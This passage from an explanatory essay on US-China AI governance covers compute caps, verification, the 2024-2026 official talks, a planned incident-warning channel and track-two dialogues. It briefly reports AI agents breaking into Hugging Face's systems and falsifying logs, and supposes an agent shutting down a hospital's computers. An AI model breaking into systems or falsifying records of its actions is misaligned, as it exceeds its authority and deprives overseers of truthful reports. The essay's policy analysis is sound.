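A training cap also doesn't stop people from using existing models dangerously. A company could run thousands of copies of a model to look for better training methods, or to break into computer networks. Scher and colleagues accept that it is much easier to check whether someone is training a new model than whether an existing one is being used for forbidden work. In 2025 they thought this was manageable because models then didn't seem capable of speeding up AI research much. Their argument has weakened as models have taken on more of that research.

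One proposal is to slow the connections between chips. Chips have usually had to exchange far more data to train a model than to run a finished one, so slow connections could make large-scale training impractical while still allowing ordinary use. But developers now do much of their training through reinforcement learning, which involves running the model many times and could be harder to separate from ordinary use.

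Research on better algorithms is also difficult to police, because a few people with ordinary computers might find an important new method. Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing researchers and checking where they work. They estimate that the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical researchers, which is few enough to monitor. But the monitoring would be intrusive, and a government could use it to control scientists for other reasons. Scher and colleagues reply that letting a few companies build superintelligence would threaten freedom more. This argument depends on superintelligence being close, but the monitoring would start immediately.

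### What happens to a country that cheats?

Sanctions might work against a small country, but neither the United States nor China could easily force the other to stop. Under the MIRI draft, both would accept in advance that their data centres might be bombed if they cheated. A nuclear power seems very unlikely to keep that promise while missiles are hitting its territory. Still, stating in advance what would trigger an attack could help prevent accidents, as under MAIM.

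The most believable penalty for cheating is that the other side would start racing again, which works only if inspectors catch the cheater before it gains a decisive lead. If inspectors discovered a 90-day training run after ten days, the other side would have time to respond, but it might not if they discovered the run on day 89.

Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option, in which each country could permanently disable the other's AI chips. That would make it harder for either country to leave the agreement and immediately start racing. But in a crisis over Taiwan, for example, each government might fear that the other would do this to cripple its economy. Requiring several countries to approve a shutdown would be safer but slower.

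Most suspected violations would probably be less clear-cut than a secret data centre. A broken power meter might look like cheating, and so might a customer misusing rented chips without the government's knowledge. For such cases, Baker and colleagues suggest starting with questions and closer inspection, then pausing use of the chips or imposing partial penalties if doubts remain. This would reduce the chance that a technical fault destroyed the agreement.

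### What would have to come first?

In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argues that companies must first agree on what to slow. They could limit models' capabilities, the compute they use, or the share of their resources that goes into developing new models. They would then need a way to check compliance, perhaps the independent evaluators that Dario Amodei has proposed placing inside companies. Finally, the US government would have to allow this coordination, make the rules binding and seek agreement abroad.

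Leicht thought President Trump wasn't interested and Congress was unlikely to act in time. Scott Singer, his co-author, calls the science of verification "nascent", and employees of the leading AI companies have asked for better tools. Work on these tools doesn't need to wait for a treaty. If American companies let outside evaluators test them, both governments could learn which methods work and which leak secrets.

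The MIRI draft also allows for a gradual start. The two countries could begin by sharing information about risks and researching verification together. Later, but still before agreeing to any limits, they could tell each other where their large data centres are and give notice of major training runs. These steps would reveal less than full inspections, and either country could withdraw if the other abused them. The steps alone wouldn't make a race much safer, but without them neither country would have much reason to trust a later promise to stop.

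China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for pacing as "fearmongering". Singer thinks the response reflects China's rivalry with the United States and may not be permanent. Beijing could change its mind if Chinese companies began to see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

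## What have the two governments agreed so far?

The United States and China have agreed to talk about the risks of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. According to the American side, their leaders also agreed that humans must be involved in major military decisions. The two governments have no public agreement to slow or limit frontier AI, and as of mid-November 2026 they hadn't explained how the channel would work.

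### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The American and Chinese governments held their first official ("track one") talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to the talks six months earlier. Tarun Chhabra, who now works for Anthropic, co-led the American delegation, and China's foreign ministry led the Chinese one. The two governments issued no joint statement. In their separate accounts, the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had complained about American restrictions. The delegations didn't meet again before Biden left office.

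Biden and Xi agreed on one point when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House said they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and an official Chinese summary included much the same statement. This was a new commitment for China, but the United States, Britain and France had already made it in 2022.

Neither country had to give up much to make the promise, because neither was known to be planning to let a machine launch its missiles. The promise is also narrow. If a president ordered a retaliatory strike because of a false warning from an AI system, a human would still have made the decision. But the two governments did put the same commitment in writing, which they have rarely managed since.

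### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit opens with a promise to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase Chinese officials have used since. Two days after the fact sheet was published, China's foreign ministry said the leaders had also agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry gave no date or agenda.

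This time the two governments put their trade negotiators in charge of the talks. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai think this is because the trade teams already meet often and have a fairly stable relationship. The researchers expected this choice to tilt the talks towards export controls and the governance of AI models.

Under this arrangement, a quarrel over tariffs or minerals could stop the AI talks too, and the current trade truce ends on 10 January 2027. Trade negotiators may also be tempted to swap a safety measure for a tariff cut, which diplomats or scientists would have less reason to do.

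### Washington, September 2026

The new dialogue began in New York in September, a few days before Xi's visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry said the dialogue was part of the two countries' eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue.

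After the summit, each government published its own account of what Trump and Xi had agreed. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) describes the American version, and The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese one:

| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
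| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Warning channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Next exchange | By November | In November |

The commitments are almost identical, which suggests the two sides negotiated the wording. The White House also said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese ministry kept calling it AI.

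The difference in names does little harm while the two governments are only talking, but it could matter if they wanted to restrict something. A promise not to build "super intelligence" might cover every chatbot or only superintelligence in the usual sense, and each side could choose the meaning that suited it.

Neither government said what would count as an incident. A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state-media account, that time had been very short, so the two countries planned to deal with specifics in November (*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*).

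### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent described his plans for the dialogue in a 10 November speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he didn't say whether the channel was working yet.

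Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). According to the Chinese account of the meeting, there would also be greater cooperation on AI and an action plan for the wider relationship, but The Straits Times reported no major breakthrough.

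Bessent gave the most specific account the next day, when he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same sentence he said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first promise would cover even a single drone choosing a single target, but the second might allow that and forbid only larger autonomous actions, such as an attack on a city or a fleet.

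VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. Xi's remark about human control is consistent with what Bessent said, but it doesn't mention armed forces. Bessent was part of the American delegation, so he was in a good position to know what the presidents had discussed. Even so, it would be hard to show that either government had broken a promise it hasn't published.

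TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. The governments would have to decide which operations are major and how much a human must do. Bessent also said that no major operation should be "launched" without a human involved. A general could meet that standard by approving an attack and then letting thousands of drones pick their own targets.

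Both armed forces can therefore keep developing autonomous weapons. In September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones, according to Timothy Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), a reposted Epoch Times article. A bill before Congress since June would require human responsibility for the American military's use of AI. If passed, it would bind the military more firmly than anything the two presidents are known to have said in Shenzhen.

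### Did the November talks take place?

The two sides set the next round of the AI dialogue for the 27th, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report that Taiwan's United Daily News published beforehand. It is unclear whether the meeting took place. The leaders' summit in Shenzhen doesn't seem to have counted as the promised exchange, because on 24 November the Chinese business outlet Caixin still described the dialogue as due that month.

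In May, the two governments agreed to create a Board of Trade, which started work in late September and held its first meeting, by video, on 13 November. Its farm-trade group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and China's commerce ministry announced the result a day later, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The AI dialogue also dates from May, but the governments have published much less about it than about the trade talks.

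This may be because farm trade is simpler. George Chen, a consultant who attended a business meeting alongside the summit, says in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that both sides may want to start with something easy so they can show results and build trust. AI talks also touch on military secrets, so the two governments will probably keep some details private.

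### How an incident channel would have to work

If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers and shut them down, Chinese officials would see an attack coming from American servers and have to decide whether Washington had ordered it. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, writes that it is unclear how either government would assure the other in such a case that it wasn't attacking deliberately.

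A warning would help only if several parties acted quickly. The company would have to find out what its agent had done and tell the US government. American officials would then have to decide the incident was serious enough to report, and someone in Beijing would have to receive the message and believe it.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring their big AI companies to report serious incidents at home. Some such rules exist, but they weren't written to support a hotline. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report most critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Since November 2025, Chinese rules have required network operators to report serious cyber incidents within one to four hours, but they cover networks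 and may not apply if an AI model misbehaves inside its developer's laboratory.

Companies may also be slow to understand their own incidents, especially if agents falsify logs as they did at Hugging Face. A developer with a four-hour deadline might have to report a break-in before knowing how many agents were involved or whether they had stopped.

The two governments would then need a threshold for warning each other. Triolo suggests that an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country could trigger an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as the hospital attack. With Triolo's threshold, the governments would learn of problems earlier but receive far more alerts, and officials may start to ignore warnings if dozens are trivial. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents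 during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly.

To agree on a threshold, the two sides must mean the same thing by "serious". Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security, has proposed that they develop a shared vocabulary of risk. Yuyuan Tantian similarly wants them to agree first on categories and grades of risk, including which kinds of model behaviour amount to a severe loss of control. Officials need such definitions to decide quickly whether to alert a foreign government, though working them out could become a way to put off harder decisions. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to warn each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that could lead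 to the detonation of a nuclear weapon, so officials on both sides knew what they had to report.

The channel also needs people to answer it. Triolo thinks this would take dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions. Political will matters as much as staff. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart, even though the two militaries already had ways to talk.

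Secrecy may be the hardest problem, because a convincing warning has to reveal sensitive information. If Washington said only that an attack was an accident, Beijing would have good reason to doubt it, since a government behind a deliberate attack would say the same. To prove its case, Washington might have to share the agent's instructions and records of what it did, which could reveal how an American company trains its models or which Chinese networks the agent had been able to enter. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how it protects such information. One solution might be to agree in advance on a short list of facts that each alert must contain, such as when the incident began, which networks it reached and how to stop it.

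Yuyuan Tantian also calls for deadlines and for consequences if a country fails to report. Deadlines are realistic, but penalties are much less so. A government often wouldn't know about an incident the other had hidden, and one that expected punishment for a late report might not report at all.

By mid-November, the two governments had publicly settled little of this. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

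| Part of the channel | Public position in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Warning each other of serious incidents |
| Officials leading the AI talks | Scott Bessent and He Lifeng |
| Start date | None given |
| Definition of an incident | None given |
| Staff at each end | Unknown |
| Response to an alert | Unknown |

The two governments may have agreed on more in private. But companies can't follow a reporting rule they don't know about, so at least part of the system would have to become public before it could work.

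### Where the two governments refuse to go

Neither government supports an international agreement to slow down AI development. At the summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology. China's foreign ministry had already dismissed Amodei's call to pace development as fearmongering.

After the Shenzhen summit, Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as Frudd reports, but that he wouldn't accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". He also spoke of "joint guardrails" without explaining what they were. He might accept a modest deal with Xi while rejecting an international regulator. A real slowdown would be much harder to reconcile with his remarks, because it would almost certainly cost American companies a lot of money.

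China is more comfortable with international bodies than the United States is. In September its foreign ministry said China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China would have more allies at the UN than in a forum run by the United States, and supporting global governance doesn't commit it to slowing down. The two governments disagree about where to make the rules as well as what they should be.

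Each government is also gathering partners. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a group of friendly countries that want secure supplies of minerals, chips and other things AI depends on. Jacob Helberg, who had earlier claimed that China was racing towards AGI, led the effort at the State Department. Japan, South Korea and Britain were among the first to sign its declaration.

China's counterpart is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. China offered to host it in Shanghai and discussed the idea with representatives of more than 30 countries, according to InfoCom's *Παγκόσμιο σχέδιο δράσης για την AI από την Κίνα* (2025). A year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 mostly poorer countries at a conference in Shanghai, Asia Times (2026) reported.

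Pax Silica is mainly about supply chains and WAICO about cooperation and rules, so a country can belong to both. South Korea, for example, took part in the Shanghai discussions and then signed the Pax Silica declaration. But if the two groups become rival blocs, an agreement to limit frontier AI would be harder to reach, because it would eventually need chipmaking countries from one bloc and many countries from the other.

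The two sides' public comments also make cooperation harder. Four days before Bessent announced the understanding on military AI, the Commerce Department issued its new chip rule, which two Chinese ministries opposed. In the CNBC interview, Bessent claimed that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models. That is wrong, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face four months earlier. Blaming China for every AI attack will make it embarrassing for the US government to use a channel for admitting attacks by American models.

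### Are the talks worth much?

Optimists think the two governments have made a useful start. Sisson told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Fudan University (2026) calls the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising" in its analysis of the May summit. Yuyuan Tantian reports that people in both countries had become more hopeful in the previous few months. It quotes Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who suggests that California could move first if Washington is slow. A state can't make a treaty with China, but it could test the incident-reporting rules that a national channel would need.

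Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, is more doubtful. He thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to the frontier to believe it can catch up. Chan considers a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chan also thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to allow talks. If Chan is right, a Chinese breakthrough could end the talks, while by McGuire's reasoning a growing American lead might make China keener to catch up than to negotiate.

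Optimists and sceptics disagree less than they seem to. McGuire accepts that dialogue can help each government understand the risks, and none of the optimists expects a treaty soon. The sceptics are probably right to doubt that talks will produce limits on frontier AI, since two and a half years of official contacts have produced none. But the incident channel could be useful even if both countries kept racing as fast as they could.

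Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, would start with a simpler exchange, in which each government explains what it fears and what it can do about those fears at home. This could matter because, if the race is a stag hunt, each side's willingness to hold back depends partly on whether it believes the other is also afraid. A private conversation between officials may be better evidence of that fear than a speech.

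Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Tariff cuts and the trade truce will probably take up much of their time, but they could still tell the public what counts as an incident and which offices will answer the alerts. Neither country would have to give up any AI development to do this.

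## What can unofficial talks between the two sides achieve?

Unofficial talks let American and Chinese experts test ideas that their governments aren't ready to propose, and they can continue when official contact stops. But they can't commit either government to anything. Participants sometimes credit them with official agreements, though most of the public evidence shows only that the talks came first. They have probably been worth their small cost, but there is no sign that they have slowed the development of frontier AI.

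### How an unofficial idea reaches a government

In track-two dialogue, academics, former officials and company staff from rival countries meet without speaking for their governments. A university or think tank on each side usually picks the team, and foundations often pay. For example, the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing run a dialogue on AI and security with money from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation.

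Most of these talks are confidential. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that people speak more candidly about sensitive issues in private and don't feel they have to reach a consensus that would become public. But confidentiality also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the talks achieve anything.

Governments sometimes use unofficial talks to test ideas before negotiating formally. China cut off military talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Sarah Beran, the White House's top China official at the time, told KPBS that the administration used unofficial dialogues to float ideas about who might attend resumed talks and what they might cover. It then negotiated through formal channels, and Biden and Xi agreed to restart the military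 talks in November 2023. Beran was about to head an organisation that runs such dialogues, so she had a reason to praise them, but she was describing her own office's work.

More often, participants publish a joint statement or brief officials when they get home. It helps if they used to be officials themselves. Colin Kahl, who has led the American team in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, previously ran policy at the Pentagon. Other participants take office later. Jerome Wiesner and Walt Rostow went to Moscow for unofficial arms control talks in late 1960, and both had jobs in the Kennedy White House a few weeks later.

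David Edelman, a former White House official who takes part in the Brookings-Tsinghua talks, argues in the Brookings Institution's *From Geneva* (2026) that people in government rarely have time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies. Outsiders can do that work, and governments can ignore the results or deny any connection with them.

Serving officials attend "track 1.5" talks in a private capacity, alongside outside experts. The officials hear the other side's arguments directly, but they tend to be more careful about what they say because everyone knows who employs them. American and Chinese officials took part in track 1.5 talks on nuclear strategy from 2004 to 2019. The talks ended without leading to regular official talks on nuclear weapons.

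### The scientists' dialogues

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together leading AI scientists from China, North America, Europe and elsewhere. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting in 2023. Each meeting has produced a public statement. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* describes the first four, and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* reports the fifth:

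| Meeting | Main message of the statement |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Governments should coordinate AI safety research and regulation |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Nobody should build AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks |
| Venice, September 2024 | Countries should prepare together for AI emergencies, require developers to show that their models are safe, and fund research on verification |
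| Shanghai, July 2025 | Developers should test and monitor advanced models, and an international body should help set red lines that others can verify |
| London, 2026 | People could lose control of increasingly autonomous AI systems |

After the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, the scientists also took their proposals to senior Chinese officials and company executives. IDAIS reports that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines. But two months later, at the first official US-China talks on AI, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to four attendees cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The earlier enthusiasm didn't become China's position. The officials who met the scientists may not have been the ones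 at the talks, or they may just have been polite.

It is also unclear how much the statements affect the companies whose staff sign them. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, signed the Beijing statement, but by 2026 his company reportedly wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". That goal doesn't strictly contradict the statement, because its red line covers only self-improvement without human approval, so a company could approve a great deal of self-improvement without crossing it.

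### Brookings and Tsinghua

The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue is smaller and deals with military AI. It began in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). The teams met in neutral countries, or online during the pandemic, and published nothing for the first few years.

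Early in the dialogue, the two sides exchanged memos about how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, thinks these were among its most useful products. As he explains in the Brookings Institution's *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), a country that thinks its rival doesn't understand the dangers has a reason to cut corners too. The memos gave each side evidence that the other's experts understood the dangers.

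The teams also played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed many of them, avoided saying which country had caused an accident, so the players could discuss the danger without defending their own side. In some games, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The choice of scenario also showed which accidents each side feared most.

In August 2024 the teams published a glossary of AI terms. For terms such as "autonomous weapons systems", they set out the two governments' own definitions for comparison instead of trying to agree on one. This is slow work, but a glossary may be more useful than it sounds, because the two governments now use different names even for the subject of their official dialogue.

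### Other channels

Several less prominent channels exist. In July and October 2023, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met privately with experts from Tsinghua and other Chinese institutions, according to Ngày Nay's *Báo Financial Times*, a Vietnamese report of a Financial Times story. Talks that include companies could be especially useful because a company can change how it trains a model without waiting for a treaty.

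The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and the China-U.S. Green Fund held the eighth round of their digital economy dialogue in Beijing in October 2025. The committee's *Consensus Agreement* (2025) lists chips and AI among the subjects. Sacks took part in several discussions of AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. But some participants told KPBS that the Trump administration pays less attention to unofficial talks than earlier administrations did.

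### Pugwash and missile defence

The best-known precedent is the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 when 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in a village in Nova Scotia. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-born industrialist, paid for the meeting. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project, was one of the main organisers.

At a Pugwash meeting in Udaipur, India, in January 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that missile defences would make the arms race worse. Their Soviet colleagues disagreed. A smaller group of American and Soviet scientists kept discussing the question, and by the end of 1967 the Americans thought the Soviet members were beginning to agree. The Soviet government agreed to arms talks in 1968, and in 1972 it signed the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences.

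In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that these contacts helped to change Soviet policy. He thinks the Soviet system made it hard for a new idea to reach the leaders, but easy for them to act on it once it had. A few well-connected scientists could therefore matter a lot. In the United States, scientists could reach politicians more easily but had to compete with many others for their attention.

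The historian James Cameron is more sceptical about the role of ideas. In *The Double Game* (2018), he argues that President Nixon never really accepted that both countries should remain vulnerable to each other's missiles, and that he agreed to limits largely because Congress was turning against missile defence. In August 1969, an attempt to block Nixon's missile defence system failed in the Senate on a tied vote. Cameron writes mainly about the American side, so his argument doesn't refute Evangelista's, but it shows that scientists' agreement wasn't enough to produce a treaty.

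The Soviet Union had other reasons to change its mind. Its missile defences worked badly, and in September 1967 the United States announced that it would build some. Soviet leaders could now expect an expensive race against a country with better electronics. Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb who hadn't attended Pugwash, also urged the leadership to accept limits that year.

Pugwash therefore probably helped Soviet experts understand the case for limits earlier, and their leaders could use that case once they had other reasons to want a deal. The deal came eight years after the argument in Udaipur. If superintelligence is only a few years away, unofficial talks on AI would have to work much faster.

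### Did track two produce the 2024 nuclear statement?

In November 2024, Biden and Xi issued a statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who has taken part in unofficial talks on military AI, told KPBS that the statement "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue" at the unofficial level.

The order of events fits his claim. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had already agreed on the same principle, and the Brookings Institution's *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* made this public in April 2024, seven months before the leaders met. But Kahl, who led the American team, was more careful than Shanahan, saying only that the principle had emerged as an area of agreement in the talks and that the presidents had later endorsed it.

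The American government thought of the idea without track two talks. It had made the same promise with Britain and France in 2022. In November 2023, an expert quoted in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* said the White House wanted to talk to China about limiting AI in nuclear command.

It is harder to explain why China agreed. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the statement took more than a year to negotiate. He says China was suspicious of American proposals to reduce risk and that Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere. He calls track-two talks valuable, but doesn't credit them with the statement. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) mentions the official AI dialogue and the two countries' support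 for each other's UN resolutions.

Officials like to take credit for diplomacy, so Sullivan's silence doesn't prove that track two did nothing. Chinese experts who had discussed the principle for years may have told their government that it was harmless. But nobody has published a Chinese document or a Chinese official's first-hand account that confirms this. Track two may well have made the agreement easier, but the evidence doesn't support Shanahan's "only".

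### Did it bring about the 2026 dialogue?

The official AI dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed to in May 2026 has a better-documented explanation. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that discussions about reviving the talks followed alarm in both capitals over Mythos, an Anthropic model that was very good at breaking into computer systems. During the transition, Sullivan had urged Trump's team to continue the dialogue, but the team hadn't seemed interested. He said this changed within a few weeks.

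Chinese experts had also been asking for official talks. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences did so at Davos in January, according to *China US launch AI dialogue*, an article in a newsletter about AI safety in China. Such experts may have helped Beijing decide what it wanted to discuss. But if Mythos hadn't appeared, the Trump administration might well have kept ignoring them.

Track two also doesn't guarantee that official talks will go well. Ryan Hass, who runs the China centre at Brookings, called the 2024 official meeting "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations. By then Brookings had been discussing AI with Tsinghua for more than four years. If track two is supposed to prepare governments for official talks, it should at least help them agree on an agenda.

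### Can the Chinese participants speak freely?

Chinese participants may not be able to contradict their government, especially on military questions, which can make the talks misleading. In 1988, for example, Soviet doctors came to Washington and repeated their government's false explanation for the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk. Some American scientists found it plausible, so a friendly scientific exchange helped the Soviet government hide its weapons programme.

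American experts should therefore not treat a Chinese colleague's assurance about a secret programme as proof that the programme doesn't exist. But Chinese participants can be useful without being independent. If Evangelista is right about centralised governments, someone close to the leadership can do more with a good argument than an outspoken critic can. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, has signed three of the IDAIS statements. She is unlikely to denounce her government in public, but officials may listen to her in private.

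Participants can also disagree about questions other than policy. Hass said in 2025 that his Chinese colleagues seemed more doubtful than the Americans that AGI would arrive soon, or at all. That is useful to know when American politicians claim that China is racing to build it.

### Can either side use the talks to spy or stall?

Both sides use talks to learn about each other. In July 2026, former American officials argued that official AI talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chinese officials presumably expect the same benefit. This can help, because a government that overestimates its rival may race harder than it needs to. But participants could give away something dangerous, such as how to use a model for cyberattacks. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* examines which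 subjects experts can discuss without revealing such secrets.

A government could also use unofficial talks as an excuse to avoid official ones. Between May 2024 and September 2026, the two governments held no official AI talks, while the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue continued. Yet its Chinese organisers don't seem to see it as a replacement for official talks. Xiao Qian, who helps to run the dialogue at Tsinghua, wrote that the long gap in them was "remarkable" (Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). A three-day meeting of experts doesn't slow either country's AI research, so unofficial talks do little harm unless a government uses them to put off official ones.

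### Do the same people keep talking to each other?

Of the 32 people whom IDAIS lists as signing the Shanghai statement, 21 had signed at least one earlier statement. Several of them had been worried about AI for years, so we can't infer much from their agreement about what most Chinese or American scientists think.

Bringing back the same people can also be an advantage. Meserole says that dinners and side conversations built trust between the Brookings and Tsinghua teams, which helped them continue online during the pandemic. But the group is changing, and the 11 newcomers in Shanghai included two people from a think tank under China's industry ministry and a co-founder of the Chinese AI company StepFun. Organisers could go further by inviting more people who doubt that AI is dangerous, since they are the ones who need persuading.

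Even a well-chosen group can't make leaders listen. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in similar talks on economics, told KPBS that unofficial talks can "buy time" and prepare for official contact, but can't make up for a lack of leadership.

### What scientists can safely work on together

American and Chinese experts can also do research together. Some safety research would be risky to share because it makes AI more capable. For example, developers use people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to behave better, and this also makes it more useful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) looks for work that avoids this problem.

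They consider four dangers. Joint research might advance AI everywhere, help the rival more than one's own side, reveal secrets, or give someone a chance to sabotage a shared system. They then compare four areas of work:

| Area | A relatively safe project | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to confirm how much compute a developer used | One side hides a flaw that lets it cheat later |
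| Shared rules and standards | A common definition of an AI incident | A country promotes standards that favour its own companies |
| Infrastructure | Software for running safety tests | Someone uses shared computers to build a dangerous model |
| Evaluations | Checking whether a model saw the test questions during training | Testers reveal how to get better performance from a model |

Bucknall and colleagues think verification research and shared standards are the easier areas for cooperation. Standards mostly record what both sides already know. Verification research usually develops ways to check claims about an AI system without improving the system. Verification tools could have hidden flaws, but scientists can reduce that danger by publishing the designs and paying people who find mistakes.

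Evaluations are harder to cooperate on because a good test has to get the best performance out of a model. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. A tester who shared a new trick like that would also help the rival get more out of its own models. The two sides could still work together on less sensitive tests, such as checking whether a model makes false claims.

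Two of the paper's 22 authors, including one of its two lead authors, work for the Safe AI Forum, which hosts IDAIS, so they have an interest in finding that cooperation is safe. The paper also doesn't estimate how much good each kind of cooperation would do. Still, its conclusion about verification has a precedent. In 1986, an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site. This showed that the Soviet Union would let foreigners monitor a sensitive site. Two years later, in an official experiment, the US and Soviet governments each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site.

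AI scientists could start with a similar project, such as testing a chip-monitoring device in a small data centre that holds no secrets. They could also draft a definition of an AI incident for the warning channel that Washington and Beijing have agreed to set up. Neither project would require a company to reveal how it trains its best models.

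## Can one person's actions make a difference to the outcome?

One person can sometimes affect a contest between governments, usually by slightly changing the chance of a good outcome. The size of that change depends on what the person knows and whom they can reach. People who doubt this often combine four separate worries: that one person's effect is too small, that someone else would have done the same thing, that governments and economic forces decide the outcome, and, hardest to answer, that nobody can tell whether an action will help or harm.

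### Is the effect too small?

The argument from size runs as follows:

1. Two governments and some of the world's richest companies are driving the race.
2. One person's effort will therefore almost certainly change nothing.
3. An effort that will almost certainly change nothing isn't worth making.

In *The Paradox of Voting*, Steelman argues that a vote almost certainly won't affect anyone else's well-being, so a person who wants to do good should probably volunteer for the hour it would take to vote.

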